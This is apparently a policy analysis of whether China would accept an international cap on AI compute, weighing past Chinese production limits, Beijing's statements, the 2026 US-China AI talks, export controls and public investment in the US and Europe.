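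China had about half of the world's Bitcoin mining power before the crackdown, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*, although its share was already falling. The state had little to lose financially because most miners were private and the main public stake was local income from selling them surplus electricity. Beijing's stated reasons for the crackdown were financial stability and energy conservation.

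The central government announced the crackdown in May 2021, and within weeks several provinces ordered mines to close. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) estimated China's reported share of global Bitcoin mining at almost zero in July and August. A blanket ban followed in September, and the reported share jumped to 22 percent that month. It was 21 percent in January 2022, second only to the United States.

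The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have rebuilt so much in a month. Their estimates rely on location data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their winnings, and a miner can fake a location by routing traffic through a foreign server. Many Chinese miners probably kept mining through the summer behind foreign addresses, then became less careful about hiding. If so, the figures exaggerate both how completely the ban worked at first and how quickly mining returned.

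Other miners took their machines abroad. Kazakhstan had 18 percent of the world's mining power in August 2021, and the global total had nearly recovered by December. Enforcement inside China remains incomplete. South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) puts China's share of world mining at 14 percent in October 2025 and reports that miners were exploiting cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some provinces.

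Bitcoin mining is easier to hide than training a large AI model. Each mining machine works independently, so an owner can spread thousands of them across small sites, some with their own off-grid power. Chips that train one model need fast connections to each other and usually sit together. Inference is more like mining, because a company can divide its users among many small sites. The experience with bitcoin therefore raises more doubt about a capacity cap that counts every chip than about a limit on the largest training runs.

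### Ozone-depleting chemicals: a treaty that paid for closures

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the closest of these cases to an international compute cap. It bound China's rivals as well as China. Industrialised countries had to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and insulating foam, by the mid-1990s. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a Multilateral Fund that richer countries financed. China joined in 1991 and became the world's largest CFC producer after factories elsewhere closed.

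The main Chinese project ran from 1997 to 2013 with $440 million in grants (World Bank 2014). Each year, companies bid, stating how much of a chemical they would give up and at what price. The project chose the cheapest offers per kilogram, paid according to results and had inspectors certify that the old equipment had been dismantled. It ended more than 100,000 tonnes of production, so the grants came to roughly $4,400 a tonne, including the cost of converting the factories that used the chemicals.

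China had shut 31 factories making CFCs or halons, a related group of chemicals, by July 2007, when it closed five of the last six. CFC production fell from 55,000 tonnes in 1998 to about 550, for use in medical inhalers, according to the World Bank's *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants* (2007). This was two and a half years early. China Daily's *China honors promise to phase out CFC* (2007) reports that the final agreement covered 122,000 tonnes of capacity. That is more than twice the peak output, so some of it may have been idle here too.

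The fund later promised China up to $380 million to end production of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, and the deal openly included unused surplus capacity, according to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013). An auction for closing data centres would probably also start by paying for idle capacity, because owners of unused chips would ask for the least money. The buyers could still gain something, since the owners could no longer switch those machines back on.

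### The CFC-11 that came back

From 2013, scientists saw that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. Air samples from two stations in South Korea and Japan contained plumes of pollution, and scientists used computer models of the wind to trace part of the extra emissions to eastern China. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives these estimates.

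| Years | Eastern China, thousand tonnes a year | World, thousand tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 56 ± 10 |
| 2014–2017 | 15 ± 4 | 70 ± 10 |
| 2019 | 5 ± 1 | 52 ± 10 |

Some emissions are legal because old foam leaks for decades, but the increase after 2012 pointed to new production after the global ban. The increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the later global fall in emissions, give or take 30 percentage points, so there may have been other sources in places that no station covers.

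Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11. The EIA suggested that the treaty had helped to revive demand for CFC-11, because the phase-out of one HCFC had raised the price of the legal alternative just as new building standards took effect. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, adds that officials watched about 50 large chemical producers closely but had much less control over the many small firms that made foam. A compute cap that raised the price of renting compute would likewise increase the reward for hiding chips, and small sites would be the hardest to check.

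Beijing first condemned the EIA's report as baseless. Within months it admitted that its monitoring system was "extremely weak" and began nationwide inspections. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which is China's own account, describes three illegal factories, one behind a seafood workshop. Six companies caught using CFC-11 in 2018 paid fines totaling 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 each, while informants could earn up to 500,000 yuan.

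Inspectors found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three factories. The extra emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year, so the raids can't have caught most of the production while it was under way. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) dates the drop in production to 2017 and 2018. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the first raids in July 2018, and others once the scandal became public.

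China received no formal penalty, but according to UNEP, the fund's committee required progress reports and suggested that an outside consultant study what had made the illegal production attractive. Japan warned that it might struggle to keep paying into the fund at the same level if recipients were still producing the chemicals. A country that receives compensation under a treaty has a reason to keep cooperating, at least while payments remain.

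Even so, the illegal production went on for years until foreign scientists and campaigners, rather than the treaty's own reporting system, exposed it. They could do so because CFC-11 drifts across borders. A hidden training run uses electricity and produces heat, but it releases nothing that a monitoring station in South Korea could trace back to it.

### The 2025 limits on data centres

Beijing has also tried to restrain part of the data-centre industry. In April 2025 a Chinese news service reported that the NDRC was reviewing AI data centres nationwide. Local governments had backed more than 200, most of them small, according to Trivium China's *NDRC probes AI data center boom amid inefficiency concerns* (2025). The resulting glut left many without enough customers.

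Projects planned after 20 March 2025 faced closer scrutiny, and the NDRC barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects, according to the Reuters report in Malay Mail. A person familiar with the review said a new project would need a contract with a buyer for its computing power and would have to reach a minimum rate of use. The report doesn't give the thresholds.

Xi made the complaint himself at a conference on cities that July. He asked whether every province had to build up AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and said officials should be judged on their debts as well as on growth and new projects. In August an NDRC official, Zhang Kailin, promised to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI and told provinces to build on their own strengths. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune, interprets this as an attempt to avoid waste without slowing China's overall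 progress.

Construction nationwide did not slow at first. China added about 801 EFLOPS of AI compute in the second half of 2025, doubling its total, and 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026.

The surge in late 2025 is poor evidence that the review failed, because projects planned before 20 March escaped the tighter rules and many would have opened in those months. The first half of 2026 is a better test. Construction slowed then, but the shortage of AI chips could explain that as well as the review could. A change in how MIIT counts might also have inflated the earlier jump. Even after the slowdown, China added three-quarters as much compute in six months as it had in total a year before.

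MIIT's totals don't separate large centres from small ones, so they can't be used to tell whether cities obeyed the ban on small projects. Cities such as Chongqing and Hohhot clearly kept their ambitions, and in 2026 the central government made the computing network a national priority. The review restricted who could build and on what terms, but it didn't cap the country's total compute. The early steel campaign also targeted the weakest plants while the strongest companies kept growing.

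### Why a surplus is a poor test

| Limit | Who wanted it | Did it bind rivals? | Could outsiders check? | Did Beijing see the product as strategic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Central government, against reluctant local officials | No | Partly, from output and trade figures | Important, but in surplus |
| Aluminium | Central government | No | Largely, because smelters are so big | Important, but close to surplus |
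| Bitcoin mining | Central government | No | Poorly, since miners could fake their location | No |
| CFCs | Treaty members, including China | Yes, and richer countries stopped first | Yes, through inspections and air samples | No, and substitutes existed |
| Small data centres | Central government | No | Hardly at all | Yes, but the limits targeted the least useful sites |

Beijing imposed four of the five limits on its own initiative, because steel mills were losing money, smelters were straining the grid, financial regulators were worried about miners, and small data centres stood half empty. A compute cap would instead require it to give up something it wants more of, at the request of the country it is trying to catch up with. The best AI chips are scarce in China, and Beijing's plan for 2030 requires more than four times the compute it had in mid-2026.

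Beijing could also change the domestic limits whenever they became inconvenient. It suspended the steel scheme in 2024 and has let aluminium output exceed the cap. If a treaty turned out badly, China could leave or cheat, but it could not quietly change the limits.

China's position in each industry matters too. It makes about half of the world's steel and 60 percent of its aluminium, so it could cap both and remain by far the largest producer. It also sets quotas for mining rare earths, which it does regard as strategic, but it dominates the world supply of them, and scarcity gives it more bargaining power. In compute, China is well behind the United States, and a freeze would keep it behind.

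The Montreal Protocol avoids some of these objections, because it was a negotiated limit and China kept most of its promises. But the terms were far more generous than any published proposal for compute. The richer countries stopped first, gave China more than ten extra years and paid for the closures. Companies could also switch to other chemicals. The grants were small, at $440 million. The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan to go into computing networks by 2030, which is about $590 billion at the exchange rate in Bloomberg's report, or more than a thousand times as much. To follow the Montreal model, an American government would have to offer to stop building first and then compensate Beijing, and no American leader has suggested anything like that.

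These cases are a better guide to how Chinese officials would carry out a cap than to whether their leaders would agree to one. Local governments would probably offer idle machines for the cuts first, and companies would try to add capacity abroad. American negotiators would have good reason to insist on a condition in MIIT's own draft steel rules, under which a plant counts towards a reduction only if its owner can prove it has been running. They would also need the limit to cover data centres that Chinese companies use overseas.

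## What Beijing has said and agreed about limits on AI

By early December 2026, the Chinese government had not publicly accepted or rejected a mutual cap on compute, and nobody had formally offered it one. In its published texts, it calls for safe AI and equal access to AI. Its spokesmen object mainly to American measures that restrict China alone.

### The official texts

China's basic position dates from October 2023, when Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative*. In it, the government calls for all countries to have equal rights, opportunities and rules in developing and governing AI. It supports discussing an international AI body under the United Nations and opposes unilateral measures that cut countries off from the AI supply chain. An equal ceiling on compute could fit this wording, but a freeze at existing stocks would fit badly because it would make the American lead permanent.

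The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 encourages governments to expand data centres, AI computing capacity and clean power, and to help developing countries do the same. On safety, it proposes risk testing, shared information about threats and stricter management of riskier systems. The only restraint it suggests on hardware is efficiency, through low-power chips and standards for energy and water use. The plan also calls for common standards for computing power, which could help negotiators of a cap on compute agree on what to count.

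A standards committee under the cyberspace regulator published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework, which is not legally binding, warns that people could lose control of advanced systems. It grades risk by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed, so a developer would not move into a higher grade simply by using more compute. The first version, from 2024, listed foreign export restrictions as a safety risk because they can interrupt the supply of chips.

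Xi has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025 that it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good", according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Such a body could in principle administer limits, but Xi described its purposes as cooperation and wider access.

Xi returned to the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, where he called for a "just and reasonable" system of global governance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026) presents the speech as four observations. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) reports that he said human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI.

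The Initiative, the Action Plan and the safety framework contain no training-run limit, capacity cap or growth limit. They don't rule one out either.

### The reply of 14 September

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown that weekend. On Monday, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. He added that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI.

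News reports disagree about what a journalist asked Guo, and the three cited here don't quote the question. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) connects his answer both to the executives' call for a slowdown and to Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. The Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, carried by the Los Angeles Times, says the question was about Amodei's essay. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* says it was about the concerns of AI executives, and notes that Guo did not comment directly on the proposals to slow down. He may therefore have been responding to the accusation against China rather than to the idea of a limit.

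The essay also combined two requests that Beijing would judge very differently. Amodei wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. But he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A government could reject that package and still accept a limit that applied equally to both countries, so Guo's reply is poor evidence of Beijing's view on a mutual cap.

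In an editorial of 13 September, the state-run newspaper Global Times attacked the order of the steps, arguing that the United States would first choke Chinese development to widen the technological gap, then open conditional talks about slowing down. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial gave little weight to Amodei's interest in coordination, but it was right that he wanted the chip controls to stay in place.

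Chinese officials worry about AI itself as well as about the United States. In an article, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. A top security official, probably in the same article, accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the best compute.

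### The talks with the United States

The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In late August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV made substantive discussions conditional on the United States proving that its own AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules (Bloomberg 2026, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*). The post was not a formal government statement, but its condition was equal treatment rather than an absence of limits.

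Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met for trade talks in New York on 20 September, and their teams also discussed AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although the Biden administration had held one in Geneva in 2024. Four days later, Xi told Trump at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

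The summit still produced a continuing dialogue and a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Bessent described its agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) does not report any mention in the speech of limits on chips or training runs. Exchanging test methods could still help with a later agreement, because governments that measure danger the same way would find it easier to agree on when to stop.

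At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi again called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

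| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| General aim | "Joint guardrails", shared testing methods and incident alerts | Coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control |
| Military use | A human involved in any major operation | No specific limit |
| Compute | No agreed limit; chip controls continue | No agreed limit; opposition to the chip controls |

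The military understanding is known from Bessent's account and did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* finds no specific military limit in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, and asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that commitment in writing. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action but is less well documented.

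BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents "minimum guardrails" as an agreed result. That phrase does not appear in the Chinese account in Global Times (2026) or in Bessent's description, and Trump's announcement referred to guardrails still to come. The evidence supports a promise to work on guardrails but not an agreement on their content.

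Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). He would probably reject a compute cap on those grounds.

As of late November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China" and insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

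Promises of human control may help to build trust, but they do not restrict China's compute. A country could double its data centres every year and still require a person to approve each missile launch.

### How export controls complicate a cap

The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

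US chip export controls already limit Chinese compute but not American compute. If Washington kept them under a mutual cap on compute, China could have a generous allowance but too few chips to use it. The United States could also tighten the controls later without breaking the cap. Beijing would therefore have reason to demand that any treaty cover the export controls as well as the cap.

Past violations of export controls would also make it harder to count chips. Suppose a Chinese company owns 10,000 Nvidia chips, 2,000 of them smuggled, and a treaty freezes every company at the stock it declares. If the company declares all 10,000, it gives American investigators evidence against its suppliers. If it declares 8,000, it breaches the treaty from the start and loses the right to replace the other 2,000. Negotiators might need to offer an amnesty for existing chips to get an accurate inventory.

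The idea of limiting compute has become associated with American export controls on chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces those controls partly to "compute governance", the same body of thought that supports international caps. Washington also had military reasons for them, but a Chinese official who first encountered compute governance as a reason to deny China chips may not see a treaty based on it as neutral.

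Lifting the controls could be part of a bargain, though the chips now on offer might not be worth much to Beijing. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. Beijing would probably ask for newer chips or chipmaking equipment, which supporters of the controls would be least willing to sell.

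### Chinese experts who favour limits

Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, signed a statement on AI "red lines" in Beijing. The statement, which foreign researchers also signed, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should be able to help people build weapons of mass destruction.

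The signatories also wanted governments to register training runs above a threshold of compute or capability. Registration gives a government much of the information it needs to enforce a ceiling, though it does not itself impose one.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects later statements of this kind, including a Chinese expert's 2025 warning that models which deceive people could pose "existential risks". MIRI has a reason to look for encouraging signs, because its own treaty proposal needs China's consent.

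Several of these experts are affiliated with the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association's creation as a significant victory for a group that had long warned about catastrophic risks. The association gives them a recognised place in international discussions, but it can't regulate companies or commit the government to a treaty.

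Others stay closer to the official line. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, argued at a Paris conference in February 2025 that cooperation on AI safety should rise above geopolitics. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she also complained that some countries were trying to shut down platforms for cooperation. In an interview in *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* (Yang, 2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University says he wants the major powers to set red lines for military AI soon. He argues that current language models are too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons.

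Support for red lines can coexist with distrust of American proposals. In June 2026, Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down or pause frontier research. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Jiang's own research centre, Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, notes that the company had reportedly just filed to sell shares at a valuation close to $1 trillion, and treats the timing as significant.

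Most of these experts want limits on what AI systems can do or on how armies use them, not on how many chips a country owns. They could help persuade Beijing to accept a training-run limit, especially one that applied only to dangerous kinds of system. Their arguments would be much less useful for a capacity cap or a growth limit, which would also restrict the compute that hospitals and factories rent.

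### Why officials object

Chinese officials complain most often about American efforts to hold China back. In April 2026 the Foreign Ministry urged Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). In July China's Ministry of Commerce told the United States to correct its "hegemonic mindset", though it asked for more dialogue on AI in the same statement. In September the ministry accused Washington of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

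The timing fits this explanation. The April statement answered an American accusation about intellectual property, and the July one answered threats of sanctions. The September statement followed American claims that Chinese companies were copying the abilities of American models by training on their output. The November objections followed the new rule on remote access. But spokesmen usually comment when asked about the news, so their complaints would cluster around American actions whatever Beijing's reasons for its policy were.

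Export controls are the most concrete part of the complaint, because they have measurable effects that Washington could reverse. Beijing has kept talking despite them, and Xi asked for closer coordination three days after the November rule. The controls probably affect the terms Beijing would demand more than its willingness to negotiate.

Development policy is the oldest part of the official position. The 2023 text already included equal rights, and in June 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman told reporters that AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers", according to China Daily. This argument also wins China support among developing countries, so it is hard to tell whether Beijing makes it out of principle or for diplomatic gain. The argument doesn't necessarily rule out a cap permanently. Chinese negotiators defended the right to develop in climate talks for years before Beijing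 agreed in 2014 that its carbon emissions would peak around 2030. A compute limit that let China grow for a decade first might appeal to Beijing in the same way.

Chinese diplomats are less open about the wish to catch up, since voicing it would mean admitting that China is behind. The evidence for this wish comes from domestic plans, such as MIIT's target to more than quadruple AI compute by 2030, and from a government engineer's remark that the target took account of technological competition. If Beijing is acting on this wish, it will resist a freeze now and become more interested in one as it approaches parity.

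Public investment does not appear in the diplomatic statements. The timing of events provides little evidence that it affects Beijing's position on AI limits, but no strong evidence against this either. The leadership made the computing network a national priority in April 2026 and agreed to AI talks with Washington the next month. In September, MIIT published its 2030 target while Xi was in Washington calling for human control of AI. Beijing stayed in the talks as its public stake grew, but compute limits were not on the agenda, so the talks did not threaten that stake.

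Officials discuss wasteful data-centre construction at home, as Xi did in July 2025, but Foreign Ministry spokesmen have reasons to avoid the subject. A spokesman who said that a cap would hurt state banks and chip funds would reveal a weakness and show the other side roughly what compensation might secure China's agreement. Complaining about containment carries no such risk, and it appeals to other countries that resent American controls.

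The same silence would be expected if the money hardly mattered, so it can't settle the question. An American offer to lift the chip controls as part of an equal, mutual cap would be more informative, because it would remove officials' most frequent objection. If Beijing still refused, the wish to catch up, military needs and the money already committed would all become more plausible explanations.

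## How public stakes in the United States and Europe differ

Private companies own nearly all AI compute in the United States, and the public stake is mostly tax that states have agreed not to collect. The EU and its member countries own several supercomputers and plan to share the cost of larger AI sites with private investors. If public ownership were the main reason for refusing a cap on compute, the United States should find one easier to accept than China would.

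### What Washington has put in

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $725 billion or so in 2026, largely on data centres. Bloomberg contrasts American spending on this scale with the draft Chinese plan to spend $295 billion over five years, or $59 billion a year. The ratio of about 12 to one exaggerates the difference in hardware, because Chinese data centres cost less to build and the draft leaves out private Chinese companies.

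Federal investments are small compared with these sums. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants that Intel had won but not yet received, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it has much less control over Intel than China Mobile's state-owned parent has over China Mobile. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking, in return for shares.

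The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for factory grants, and a separate tax credit covers 35 percent of what a company invests in a chip plant. Investors have paid or promised about 687 billion yuan, or roughly $100 billion, to the three phases of China's Big Fund. If chip sales fell, the Big Fund's shares would lose value. The United States would lose jobs and tax revenue, but its government would lose little of its own capital, except what it has invested in Intel.

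The federal government has also made a few commitments involving land and power. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for data centres that private developers would build and pay for. It later lent $1 billion to the energy company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years, so the loan is safe as long as Microsoft keeps paying, even if a cap leaves Microsoft with more power than it needs.

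One of the larger federal benefits is a tax deduction, so it doesn't appear as spending. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they buy it. A company that bought 10,000 H100s for $310 million would save about $65 million that year at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. Without the rule, it would save the same amount over several years. The rule therefore works like an interest-free loan from the Treasury, which the company repays through higher taxes later if it is still making a profit.

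Public research compute is tiny by comparison. In 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional AI hubs, an amount the four companies would spend in about 73 minutes at their planned 2026 rate. The federal money pays for coordination, specialist staff and training, while states, universities, companies and donors help pay for the computers.

Officially, private investors would bear the losses if the boom ended. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the federal government might guarantee borrowing for AI infrastructure, and later withdrew the remark. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout. Such promises are hard to keep in a crisis, as the bank rescues of 2008 showed.

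### Tax that the states don't collect

Thirty-six US states have subsidies specifically for data centres, but only 11 of them disclose which companies benefit, according to the campaign group Good Jobs First, cited in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026). The most common large subsidy is an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Its cost rises automatically when companies buy more, so a state can lose far more revenue than it expected without approving any new spending.

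Virginia has the best-documented costs. Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reports that the legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that data centres had avoided $2.7 billion in state taxes over ten years, including $1 billion in the last year. By June 2026 the tax exemption's estimated cost had reached $1.9 billion a year, up from about $1.4 million when it began, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026).

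*Lame duck data center legislation?* (Henry, 2026) reports that Ohio's exemption cost almost $1.57 billion in 2025, nearly 12 times what officials had forecast. The figure comes from the state's tax department, not an audit. Adding the $1 billion that Texas reportedly spent in its 2025 fiscal year brings the yearly cost for the three states to about $4.5 billion, or 0.6 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

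Supporters say the exemptions pay for themselves in jobs and investment. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation credits data centres with 69,600 jobs and more than $9 billion of the state's economic output in 2025, according to WVXU's *Voters pushed back on data centers* (2026). The foundation consulted the industry, and its total includes indirect jobs as well as 14,257 direct ones. JLARC's research on Virginia suggests that most of the benefit comes during construction. A typical site needs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 once it opens, according to Mountain Media News' *The exemption Virginia can’t price and won’t stop*.

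A sales-tax exemption is more like a Chinese city's operating subsidies than its shareholdings or loan guarantees. If a cap stopped companies from buying servers, the exemption would cost Ohio nothing more, though the state would lose the jobs and other taxes that construction brings.

American counties have more to lose than the states. Data centres brought Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, about $733 million in tax revenue in fiscal 2023, according to a figure Scott cites from the state's then governor. Much of that is property tax on the computers inside the buildings. The county would keep most of it under a freeze that let owners replace worn-out chips, but would lose revenue every year under one that didn't.

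### Europe's plan to share the cost

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise 20 billion euros for AI gigafactories, sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Under the funding rules, the EU pays up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, the participating countries pay at least as much, and private investors cover the rest. If the equipment for one site cost 4 billion euros, and the EU paid its full share and the host country only matched it, each would pay 680 million euros and private investors would pay the remaining 2.64 billion.

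The €20 billion was a target for public and private money combined. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, which proposed about 60 sites but did not commit anyone to pay. If a cap were adopted before investors signed contracts, European governments would have to give up an announced goal but would lose very little money.

Europe already has smaller public machines. The EU paid for half of JUPITER, a supercomputer in western Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and German governments paid for the rest. If a rule shut it down, the public would bear the whole loss, but a scientific computer earns little income for a cap to take away. The French and Italian states also own 27.5 percent of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, which mostly supplies car makers and factories rather than AI data centres.

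American companies run many of the private data centres that Europeans use. In a worldwide sample of projects outside the United States, with data through 2024, Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 48 percent by value, and 56 percent of those meant for AI. Europe was one of the regions where American operators were common. A cap enforced by European governments could therefore impose losses on American shareholders.

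### Owners, courts and voters

| | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the compute? | Private companies, state telecom operators and city companies | Almost entirely private companies | Private companies, many of them American, and some public supercomputers |
| Who bears losses? | Private shareholders, state owners, state banks and cities | Shareholders and private lenders first | Private investors, with the EU and national governments sharing losses on joint projects |
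| Who can order a halt? | The Party leadership, through ministries, permits and appointments | Congress nationally; states and some local voters can stop new sites | National governments for buildings; the Commission can restrict dangerous models |
| Who can sue? | Companies can challenge an individual decision but not a general rule | Companies, investors, states and residents | Companies and governments, in national and EU courts |
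| How do investors lobby? | Privately, through ministries and provinces | Openly, with lobbyists, campaign money and union allies | Through the Commission, the European Parliament and national governments |
| How exposed are pensions and stock markets? | Less, because households rely more on property and bank deposits | Heavily, through funds that track the stock market | Moderately, partly through American shares |
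| Can governments withdraw subsidies? | Yes, by order, though cities may find other ways to pay | Easily for new projects, with difficulty for signed agreements | Yes for new aid; the Commission can also make companies repay illegal aid |

Millions of Americans have a financial interest in AI through the stock market, without any public ownership. In late 2025 seven technology companies, including Nvidia and the four large data-centre builders, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If a cap cut the value of all seven by 30 percent, a pension fund that tracked the index would lose about 10 percent. That loss could matter more to a president than the government's shares in Intel.

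In China, losses would reach the public less visibly. A state bank that lost money on data centres could pay a smaller dividend to the Ministry of Finance or need new capital from it. Taxpayers would eventually bear part of the cost, but it would not appear in a monthly pension statement.

### Illinois stops signing new agreements

In June 2026, after the legislature failed to pass new rules for data centres, Governor JB Pritzker ordered Illinois to stop processing new agreements for its data-centre tax exemption from 1 July. The speaker of the state House said that a pause on the tax break "wasn't even close" to having enough support among Democrats (CBS News, *Gov. JB Pritzker suspends tax breaks for data centers, urges more discussion*). An electrical workers' union also objected (Miller, 2026, *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements*).

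The governor could stop future subsidies without a vote, but he did not change the existing ones. By the end of 2025 the state had signed 34 agreements, each offering tax exemptions for up to 20 years, according to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Center Investment Program 2025 Annual Report*. If the owner of 10,000 H100s replaced them every five years at the same price, it would avoid about $19 million in state sales tax on each set, or about $78 million over 20 years.

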